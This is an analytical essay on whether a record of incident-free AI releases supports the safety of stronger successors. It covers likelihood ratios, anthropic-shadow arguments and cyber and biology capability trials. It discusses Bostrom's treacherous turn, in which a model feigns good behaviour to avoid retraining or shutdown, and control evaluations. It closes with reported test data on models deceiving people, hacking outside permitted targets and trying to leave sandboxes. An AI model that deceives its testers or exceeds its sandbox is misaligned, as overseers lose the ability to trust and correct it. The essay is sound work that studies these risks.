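Simply expanding a deployment shortens the period for which a developer can be confident of no accident. In an example with simple industrial vehicles, the developer starts adding ten vehicles a month after two years without an accident. The period of 95% confidence then drops to ten months, because a larger fleet covers the same amount of driving sooner. If the developer adds only three a month for the first year, the period falls no lower than 15.4 months.

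The method requires that the vehicle and its use stay the same. Summer driving, for instance, is a poor sample of winter driving. An older version's record can count for a newer version only if somebody convincingly shows that the changes did not reduce safety. Bishop and colleagues warn that with machine learning even a repair may reduce it, and a series of fixes might just push the failure rate up and down. A single accident also ends the argument, because it shows that the system is not faultless.

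### What changes when the model gets stronger

A stronger AI model breaks these assumptions. It can do things its predecessor could not, and people use it for new purposes and trust it with larger tasks, such as running a company's servers overnight instead of explaining how servers work. How much each change matters depends on the kind of harm.

A developer may have good reason to think the new model makes no more ordinary mistakes than the old one, since it probably misreads fewer questions and writes fewer broken programs. But if it makes half as many mistakes per task, and people give it tasks where each mistake does ten times as much harm, the expected harm per task is five times what it was. People often delegate more because a model performs better, so the two changes tend to happen together.

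Salako and colleagues list situations that justify a claim that a new system is no worse than an old one. One of the best is adding an independent safety monitor to the old system, because the combined system fails only where the old one would also have failed. By contrast, when a developer replaces a model with a stronger one and keeps the same filters, the stronger model can usually do all the harmful tasks the weaker one could, and more. An assessor therefore has reason to expect the new model to be more dangerous in the hands of a criminal, unless it also refuses more reliably or the filters improve.

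This suggests that if a developer adds a monitor to a model already in use, the model's clean record is still good evidence about the new arrangement, apart from the small chance that the monitor introduces a fault. Salako and colleagues also accept evidence from a harsher environment as support for use in a milder one. An AI developer could apply this by having attackers more skilled than any it expects in public use spend months trying to get past a set of filters. But the test would have to use the new model, because a stronger model may help an attacker in ways the filters were not built to recognize.

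It is harder to say whether the record carries over for misalignment. If the developer trained the new model more carefully, that gives some support to the claim that it behaves no worse than its predecessors. But Salako and colleagues point out that although better methods produce better systems on average, a good process can still produce an unusually poor one.

European engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform (the unit that tracks a rocket's motion) in Ariane 5, whose Flight 501 failed in 1996. The unit had an excellent record, but only on Ariane 4 flights. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a case where people wrongly believed that the new environment would be no more demanding than the old.

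### Harms that nobody expected from weaker models

If people who warn of catastrophe never expected weaker models to cause one, the lack of one so far should change their minds very little, by an amount they can calculate with Bayes' theorem.

Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the claim that the next model is dangerous under the safeguards the developer proposes. Let *L* be the probability that the weaker model would have stayed harmless even if this claim is true. If the claim is false, assume that the weaker model was certain to stay harmless. After the weaker model's clean record, the probability that the next model is dangerous is

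0.2 × *L* / (0.2 × *L* + 0.8)

*L* is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When *L* is close to 1, the evidence barely changes the probability of the claim. An *L* of 0.99 lowers it from 20% to 19.8%, while an *L* of 0.5 lowers it to 11.1%. The two people should draw quite different conclusions from the same record because they expected different things of the weaker model.

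A longer series of models helps much only if the ratio for each is well below 1. Five incident-free models with a ratio of 0.99 each would lower the probability from 20% to 19.2%, and five with a ratio of 0.5 would lower it to 0.8%. Even these reductions may be too large, because all five models may have stayed harmless for the same reason, such as a lack of interest among criminals.

Pessimists could choose *L* after the fact, which is another reason to judge them by forecasts they made in advance, as Jack Clark did with his own about GPT-2. Someone who wrote in 2024 that the next model had a 50% chance of causing a disaster should now be much less worried, but someone who expected the danger to begin only with models able to work alone for weeks need not revise that forecast until such models have been in use for a while.

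Evidence can still change the pessimist's view, even with *L* at 0.99. Suppose the weaker model had a 1% chance of causing a serious incident if its successor is dangerous and a 0.1% chance if it is not. A clean record then lowers the pessimist's probability that the successor is dangerous from 20% to only 19.9%, but an incident raises it to 71%. This difference comes from how likely each outcome was, not from bias. Nearly everyone expected a clean record, so it could not change their estimates much.

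Developers often gave a reason to expect no incidents from weaker models. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that AI companies had for a couple of years justified releases by showing that their models could not do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that companies implicitly relied on low test scores. A model that cannot pass a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon.

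This inability argument can be a good reason to release a model. But if the model could not do the harm, optimists and pessimists would both have predicted a clean record, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A developer that released a model because it was too weak to be dangerous cannot use its harmlessness as evidence that a capable model would be harmless. The clean record also doesn't show that the developer's filters work against dangerous requests, because the model couldn't have given dangerous help even without them.

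A record of incident-free releases lends some support to the developer's testing. If the tests had badly underestimated a model, someone might have found and used the ability they missed, so a clean record suggests that the tests have not been missing abilities that are easy to find and exploit. This support can carry over to the next model if the developer tests it in the same way and the tests still work on it. However, tests may stop working as models improve. Lab-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Once models do this well, their scores no longer show that they lack the ability being tested.

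Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, told Transformer that inability arguments would fail "over the next year". OpenAI had stopped relying on one, at least for hacking, by September 2026, when it limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Chan, developers must instead show that a model cannot do dangerous things while people are watching it very closely, which is a claim about their countermeasures. The records of models released because they were judged incapable of dangerous things have almost no bearing on that claim.

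### How a smooth rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in harm

The previous argument depends on the assumption that a model only somewhat better than its predecessor might be dangerous when the predecessor was not. Simple arithmetic shows how. A harmful task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, might take 30 steps and fail if any one of them fails. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability *p*³⁰.

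| Success per step | Success at the whole task | Expected successes in 100 attempts | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.002% | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 80% | 0.12% | 0.12 | 88% |
| 90% | 4% | 4 | 1% |
| 97% | 40% | 40 | practically none |
| 99% | 74% | 74 | practically none |

A developer that watches only for successful attacks sees none from the 70% model and probably none from the 80% model, but the 90% model succeeds in about 4% of attempts. Between the 80% and 90% models, success at each step rises by the same ten points as before, but success at the whole task rises about 34-fold. Going from 90% to 97% is a smaller improvement at each step, yet it raises success at the whole task from about 4% to about 40%.

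One new skill can have a similar effect. If the 80% model learns to notice when a step has failed and retry it once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 96% of the time. The chance of completing the task rises from 0.12% to 29%, although the model is no better at any single attempt.

Real tasks are more forgiving than this in some ways. A skilled criminal can do the steps that the model often fails, so a weaker model may help a few experts before it can help anyone else, and harm then rises more gradually. Attackers can also try again. If a model completes each step 90% of the time, there is only a 1% chance that 100 attempts all fail, so if many people had been trying, an incident would have served as a warning before models reached 97%. Harm is most surprising in tasks that people rarely attempt, or where the first success is already a catastrophe.

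This arithmetic is a reason not to rely on a record of harms, but the harm can still be predicted. A developer that measures success at each step can see it rise from 70% to 80% and calculate the effect of reaching 90%. Whether real models improve this smoothly has to be measured, and tests comparing successive models have found some jumps.

### The treacherous turn

In the cases discussed so far, the stronger model causes harm because it can do more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described another possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), that an AI system might behave well only while it is weak. He imagined a system whose goals conflict with those of its makers and which is clever enough to understand its position. While it is weak, it behaves well because its makers would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough that they can no longer stop it, it has no reason to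 keep pretending. Bostrom called this change the *treacherous turn*.

A developer that keeps such a system in a sandbox and releases it only if it behaves well learns very little, because a friendly system and a hostile one that understands the test would both pass. The likelihood-ratio problem arises here for a different reason than it does with a model that has a clean record because it lacks an ability. Bostrom's system behaves well on purpose, so testing its abilities thoroughly would not reveal the danger.

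The change can also happen without deceit. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system's makers tell it to make someone happy. While it has only ordinary means, it does this by being pleasant and useful. Once it can put electrodes in the person's brain, it does that instead, because it is a more effective way to reach the same goal. Its makers would have had no warning of this from its earlier behaviour.

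Bostrom's argument is only about what could happen. For good behaviour to be no evidence of friendliness, a hostile system must behave exactly as a friendly one would whenever somebody might notice the difference. This requires it to understand its situation, to want something that waiting would help it get, and to keep up the pretence without a mistake. A system that can do only some of this would behave well less often than a friendly one, so good behaviour would be some evidence of friendliness.

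People who are less worried argue that a model's dispositions (what it tends to do when it has the opportunity) may change gradually from one version to the next, because developers usually train the new model in much the same way and on much of the same data. If earlier models were honest because of how they were trained, the next one probably will be too. This argument assumes that training methods stay similar, but developers do change them, for instance by rewarding models for finishing long tasks instead of for pleasant answers. It also assumes that the old model's behaviour showed its disposition, but the system with the electrodes had the same disposition throughout and behaved differently only when it had new means.

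Another reply is that early attempts at deception ought to be clumsy, because deceiving people well takes skill, and models presumably won't acquire the wish to deceive and the skill to do it perfectly at the same moment. Suppose the wish appears in one model and persists in the next two, and the developer has a 90% chance of catching it in the first, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, as the models get better at hiding it. The chance that all three escape notice is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 3.2%. A developer who initially put the probability of this scenario at 20% should lower it to 0.8% after catching nothing in all three models, but only to 16.7% after testing the third alone.

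These figures are invented, but they show what the reply depends on. There has to be a period in which models tend to deceive but are bad at it, and the developer has to build models during that period, examine them closely, and respond properly to what it finds. If the developer punishes each visible attempt until the attempts stop, it may have removed the tendency or taught the model to deceive more carefully, and the record would look the same in both cases. Bostrom anticipated some of this in a story where early AI systems cause accidents, engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter systems are safer, which is true only until a system is smart enough to plan.

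According to Transformer, researchers had already observed models such as OpenAI's o1 trying to defeat safety measures. If so, this supports the prediction that clumsy attempts come first, but it makes the reply less comforting, because nobody can argue from the absence of such attempts. Redwood Research's answer is a *control evaluation*, in which the developer assumes that the model is trying to get past the safety measures and has people, often with AI help, work out how it might succeed. A developer can pass this test without knowing the model's goals, though the test's reliability depends on the attacks the testers think of.

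Releasing models in small steps is supposed to limit the surprise, whatever its cause. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, the first one to misbehave should be only slightly beyond the developer's control. But each step must add little potential harm, and the 30-step task shows that a modest improvement in ability can add a lot. The developer also has to wait long enough at each step for problems to appear, and must still be able to withdraw the model when they do. A treacherous turn would defeat this approach if the system waits to misbehave until the developer can no longer withdraw it.

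A developer could also apply the bootstrapping method in small steps by keeping the new model unchanged, giving it to a few users with limited permissions, and expanding access only as the model's own clean record grows. Problems that show up in everyday use would appear while few people depend on the model. This approach would protect much less against an attack that takes a year to prepare, or against a model that behaves well as long as its access is limited.

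## Survival as evidence about catastrophes

When a criminal uses an AI model to steal from bank accounts, the victims can complain and the developer can count the complaints. An event that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that none has happened, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the conditions people need in order to observe anything also limit what they can observe.

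In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle collider could set off a process that destroys the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays with far more energy than any collider would soon reach had struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, and that both were still there. The argument from incident-free AI releases resembles theirs but rests on a much shorter record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, objected to this kind of reasoning because observers can never find that their own species has failed to survive.

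### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) measures the effect with a small model from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). Its example is a supervolcanic eruption like the one at Toba, in Sumatra, some 74,000 years ago, which by one speculative estimate cut the human population to about 1,000. Let *P* be the probability that such an eruption happens in a given stretch of the past, and *Q* the probability that humanity survives if it does.

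Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, with *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and everyone lives. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and on 50 of those, or about 9%, people find an eruption in their past. The true figure was 50%. In general, the probability that a survivor's past contains the event is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

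Ćirković and colleagues measure the survivors' overconfidence by dividing *P* by this figure, and here the result is 5.5. In the table, *P* stays at 50% while the event becomes deadlier.

| Chance of surviving the event (*Q*) | Survivors who find it in their past | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500.5 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite |

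When *Q* is zero, no survivor finds the event in their past, whatever *P* was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity, and reject Hut and Rees's argument for this reason. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the histories that nobody could find in their own past.

### Thomas's reply

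The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it addresses the wrong problem. The 9% is how often survivors would find an eruption in their record if *P* were 50%, whereas people estimating a risk know the record and want to find *P*. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that they must also count their own survival as evidence, since survival is more likely where eruptions are rare.

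Suppose people have survived 11 periods and find one eruption in their past, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. They want to know whether the risk of an eruption in each period is one in 11, the rate in their record, or one in two.

| | If *P* is 1 in 11 | If *P* is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% |
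| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.05% |

Taken alone, the second row favours the higher risk by about four to one, which is the anthropic shadow. But the first row favours the lower risk by about 280 to one. Together they favour the lower risk by 72 to one, exactly the ratio that one head in 11 coin flips would give.

The two effects always cancel in this model. The probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, with people surviving every one, is *Qᵏ* times the probability of *k* heads in *n* flips of a coin that lands heads with probability *P*. Since *Qᵏ* is the same for every value of *P*, it does not change how strongly the record supports one value over another. If *Q* is zero, the probability of surviving *n* periods is (1 − *P*)ⁿ, the formula behind the rule of three. On Thomas's view, then, a long survival puts the same upper bound on the risk of extinction as an equally long clean record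 puts on the risk of any other harm.

Thomas also asks whether it matters that the survivors could not have lived to see a fatal eruption. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill would have survived a fatal eruption on Earth, but Jack would not. They know the same geology and history, and each knows that the other exists. Jill can treat Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill because he has the same evidence about eruptions.

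### Russian roulette with two guns

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) shows how the disagreement could affect a decision. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger and survives.

A player who counts survival as evidence is now 99.9% sure of holding the safer gun, while one who takes survival for granted, because a dead player couldn't observe anything, still puts the chance at 50%.

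Now both players must fire again, and may switch guns. The first player keeps the same gun. The second sees no difference between the guns and would switch for a dollar. Before the game starts, someone who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who plans to switch has about a one in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to fire the dangerous gun once.

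Jonas Moss, who had argued against Crisford in the comments, conceded that it looks incoherent to assume survival when learning about the gun but not when deciding whether to fire it again. Moss withdrew the original argument but was still "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

A similar exchange followed when Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Will Howard described a game in which players repeatedly draw a ball from a jar, put it back, and are out if it is red. At some point the game master offers the remaining players a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of losing. Howard first thought that players should ignore the fact that they had never drawn red, because this is true of everyone still in the game. He changed his mind after simulating it. If 1,000 players have jars with 1%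 red balls and 1,000 have jars with 50%, ten draws leave about 904 of the first group and one of the second. Nearly everyone still playing has a 1% jar, so they should draw again rather than accept the 10% chance of losing.

These players use the same gun or jar each time, whereas a developer that releases a stronger model is taking a different risk. The incident-free release of a weaker model is evidence about the stronger one only to the extent that the two are alike.

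### Where the two sides part

The remaining disagreement is about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two well-known rules. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people favour hypotheses that make their own existence more likely, which tend to be those with more people. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, they reason as if they were randomly chosen from a wider group of observers, the *reference class*. Philosophers disagree about who belongs in that class.

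A forum user named Trammell compared the rules in Rose's thread. Suppose the yearly risk of a fatal eruption is either one in two or one in ten, each equally likely at first, and the world lasts at most two years. After a safe first year, both rules give the higher risk a probability of 36%, as ordinary Bayesian updating does. Lukas Finnveden then pointed out that the self-sampling figure rises to 38.5% if two planets share the same unknown risk. With a vast number of planets it rises to 41%, so a safe year still lowers the estimate from its initial 50%, but by less.

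The full shadow, in which a safe year leaves the probability at 50%, requires a reference class containing only people living at the same stage of their planet's history. Finnveden thought this choice was wild, and Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for it. Brewer and colleagues claim that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough, a condition that this narrow class seems not to meet. Thomas would rather not rely on either rule. He holds that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally use it as their probability, even when the event affects how many people will exist.

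Thomas and Crisford make the stronger case, mainly because the opposing view leads to such bad choices in the roulette game. But the underlying theory is unsettled, and a cautious person might give survival a little less weight as evidence than Thomas does.

The choice between the two approaches may also make only a modest difference. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow by using the ages of planets instead of Earth's survival. For events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached, they estimated with 95% confidence that the typical wait is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts survival directly and gets a minimum of about 4.5 billion years, essentially by applying the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang.

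Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks the anthropic shadow probably shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of only ten to 100, which still leaves millions of years. His more alarming suggestion is that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. If survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way, it is also evidence against this, because a planet that had been so close to disaster for so long would probably not have survived.

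### Ordinary survivorship bias

*Survivorship bias* is the mistake of treating the cases that survive a selection as typical of the whole group. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to aircraft in the Second World War. Analysts could examine only the planes that returned, as *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains, so they never saw the damage that brought planes down. Investors make the same mistake if they judge a strategy only by the funds that still exist.

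Whether survivors are good evidence depends on how they were chosen. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be strong evidence. Thomas notes that humanity's situation is not exactly like either case, so he bases his conclusion on the comparisons with Jill and coin flips instead.

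The record of AI releases can suffer from ordinary survivorship bias. Suppose a developer trains ten models, holds back two after worrying tests, and releases the other eight without incident. Those eight releases are evidence about models that pass the developer's tests, but they don't show that the other two would have been harmless. Similarly, a survey of AI companies still in business leaves out any that closed after a disaster. People can fill these gaps, unlike those caused by the anthropic shadow, because the missing models and companies existed and researchers can look for them.

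### Which AI harms are affected

Ćirković and colleagues expected the anthropic shadow to distort estimates only for hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors, that are uncertain enough, and whose frequency people judge mainly from Earth's own past. Most AI harms do not meet the first condition. People survive fraud and cyberattacks on power grids and can report them. Even if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon that killed a million people, more than 99.9% of humanity would still be alive to record it.

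Even a far worse attack would produce only a small selection effect. If it killed one person in ten, each person would have a 90% chance of surviving. Setting *Q* to 0.9 and *P* to 0.5 in the formula gives 47%, close to the true 50%. For all these harms, a developer can treat a clean record as ordinary evidence, limited mainly by the shortage of data.

The two sides disagree most about extinction, but AI's history is too short for the disagreement to matter much. Suppose someone thinks the AI models of the past five years carried a yearly extinction risk of either 1% or 0.1%, and finds both equally likely. If survival counts as evidence, five safe years lower the probability of the 1% risk from 50% to 48.9%. Otherwise it stays at 50%, so the two sides differ by only about one percentage point.

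The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence would matter much more to someone whose higher estimate of the risk was 50% a year. If survival counts, it would cut the probability that this estimate is right from 50% to 3%. But people who expected extinction only from much stronger models made no such forecast, so their view hardly depends on the outcome of the dispute.

A permanent loss of control over AI systems is a less clear case, because people might live through it. They would know what had happened but could no longer decide how to build the next model, so any developer still choosing safeguards must be in a world where this has not happened. Crisford gives a comparable example in which catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People under a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average, but they need no special correction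 for this, because the blue sky is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare. Even someone who makes an exception for extinction because nobody could observe it has less reason to make one for a loss of control that people would notice.

Both sides can agree on evidence that does not depend on humanity's survival. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers can estimate the risk of colliding with a black hole from what they know about nearby stars, and that the anthropic shadow barely affects this estimate. A developer can likewise test whether a model tries to break out of a sandbox. If the sandbox holds, the testers will be there to record the result either way.

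## Tests that compare successive models

Before releasing a model, a developer can run the same tests on it and its predecessor. This directly checks the most doubtful premise of the argument from an incident-free record, that the next model resembles the earlier ones. The developer does not have to wait for harm to occur, and a good test also measures partial progress towards a dangerous ability. In the tests published so far, ability has nearly always risen from one model to the next, by amounts that were hard to foresee, while behaviour has improved in some cases and worsened in others.

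### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic, for example, the small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, while a version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did clearly better.

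Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right can turn small gains into a jump, as in the 30-step task described earlier. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, its performance rose smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two strict ways of scoring. In image-recognition systems, they produced sudden "abilities" by choosing a strict enough score.

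Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tests, even under smooth measures, models did no better than guessing until their training loss (roughly, their average error in predicting text) fell below a certain point. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task brings the ability out in weaker models. This helped them predict some jumps in advance, but only for models that took up to four times as much computing power to train.

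### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability both by whole attacks finished and by steps completed. It built The Last Ones, a *cyber range* (a simulated network for practising attacks) with 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In the April 2026 results, given in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in three of its ten attempts, the first model to do so.

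The share of attacks finished rose from zero with Opus 4.6 to 30% with Mythos Preview, while the number of steps completed rose by a little over a third. The step count is firmer evidence because the difference in finished attacks could be luck. If the two models were equally good at finishing and had three successes in 20 attempts between them, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten.

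AISI could not have predicted when a model would first complete the attack, even from the step count. The second half of the range might have been much harder than the first, or a single step might have been holding Opus 4.6 back. AISI warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a later comparison of openly downloadable models with closed ones, that one cannot tell from a stalled attempt whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. A successor could overcome either problem without improving much at anything else.

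AISI then tested a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI remarks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that notable jumps don't always require a new release. A record kept by model name may therefore come from a different version than the one now in use.

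The same confusion affected public comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The April version was much better at writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws), but many of the tests couldn't show this because both models already scored near the maximum.

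Trends across many models have also been an unreliable guide. AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*, which here is the time a human expert would need for hacking tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Over a year, time horizons would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in July AISI ranked their results among the largest jumps it had observed.

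It is uncertain how far the two models exceeded the trends, because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Both models completed nearly all of them, despite a deliberately low limit on how much text they could process. AISI could not tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. A developer setting safeguards in March 2026 would have had a careful forecast, based on years of data, that was too low.

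AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, its hardest so far, simulates a company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

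Both Astra models had a 100% success rate, so that measure no longer distinguishes them, but time and cost do. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the later model.

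AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off, against a network with automated protection but no human defenders. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a faulty router let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show that Astra could break into any well-run company. These faults matter less for comparing the models, provided Sol had the same advantages.

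Some releases do closely resemble their predecessors. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-5.5, and its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe software flaws that Sol found. Irregular concluded that the previous generation already had this ability. On this evidence, someone arguing from past releases could reasonably have said that Sol needed little more protection against hacking than GPT-5.5 did.

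The next model in the series, by contrast, scored sharply higher on FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of attacks on real products, according to the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular judged that people who used Astra for attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra, but success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

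So the small improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol did not indicate how large the improvement from Sol to Astra would be. A developer can predict with some confidence that its next model will be at least as good at hacking as the last, but it has much less reason to be confident about how much better the model will be or which skills will improve. It needs to know both to decide whether its current safeguards will be enough.

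### A null result in biology

The largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology found no significant effect (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

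Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed beforehand had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The result counts against one specific fear, that the models of mid-2025 would turn most beginners into competent virologists, though someone might cite it as evidence that warnings about AI and biological weapons in general were exaggerated.

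The trial is weak evidence against smaller effects. With nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

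Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, the first core task, compared with 55% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

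Helping people more with one task barely raises the share who complete the whole sequence if many then fail at another. Suppose 5% of beginners complete the sequence without help, and a model raises success at growing cells from 55% to 69% but changes nothing else. If the tasks are independent, about 6.3% will complete the sequence with the model's help. A trial of 153 people is too small to detect that difference. A later model that also helped with the remaining obstacles could have a much larger effect.

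The transcripts show that one of those obstacles was the models' frequent mistakes in analysing DNA sequences. Participants got usable instructions for routine procedures but struggled with a task that required this analysis. People with models also found them less helpful as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube above any single model. Some of these limits may persist because they come from the users and from laboratory work itself, which is hard to learn from text. But a better model can fix errors in sequence analysis, and Hong and colleagues mention newer specialist systems that make fewer of them.

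Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Most of the trial took place before OpenAI released GPT-5, which participants could use only in about the last two weeks. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had programs to reserve the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted defenders. These programs don't contradict the trial, because they control access rather than measure how much the model helps beginners. But they suggest that OpenAI did not consider reassurance from early models enough for later ones.

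A developer can fairly use the trial to argue that high scores on written biology tests overstate what beginners can do in a laboratory. This argument applies to later models better than the null result does, because the gap between reading about a procedure and carrying it out depends partly on people. Finding out whether a new model has closed that gap requires running the trial again with more participants.

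### How behaviour changed across Claude models

Unlike ability tests, which measure whether a model can do something harmful, behaviour tests measure whether it does. Anthropic published one of the most complete comparisons of behaviour across successive models in September 2026. After several of its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises that were meant to be isolated, the company simulated similar situations and ran eight models through them.

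One simulation was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model had to hack into a target to find a hidden piece of information. The only solution lay outside the permitted targets, so a well-behaved model would have to give up. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In another simulation, the model had ordinary programming jobs that it could not complete without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox, and Anthropic counted the runs in which it tried.

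| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture-the-flag) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

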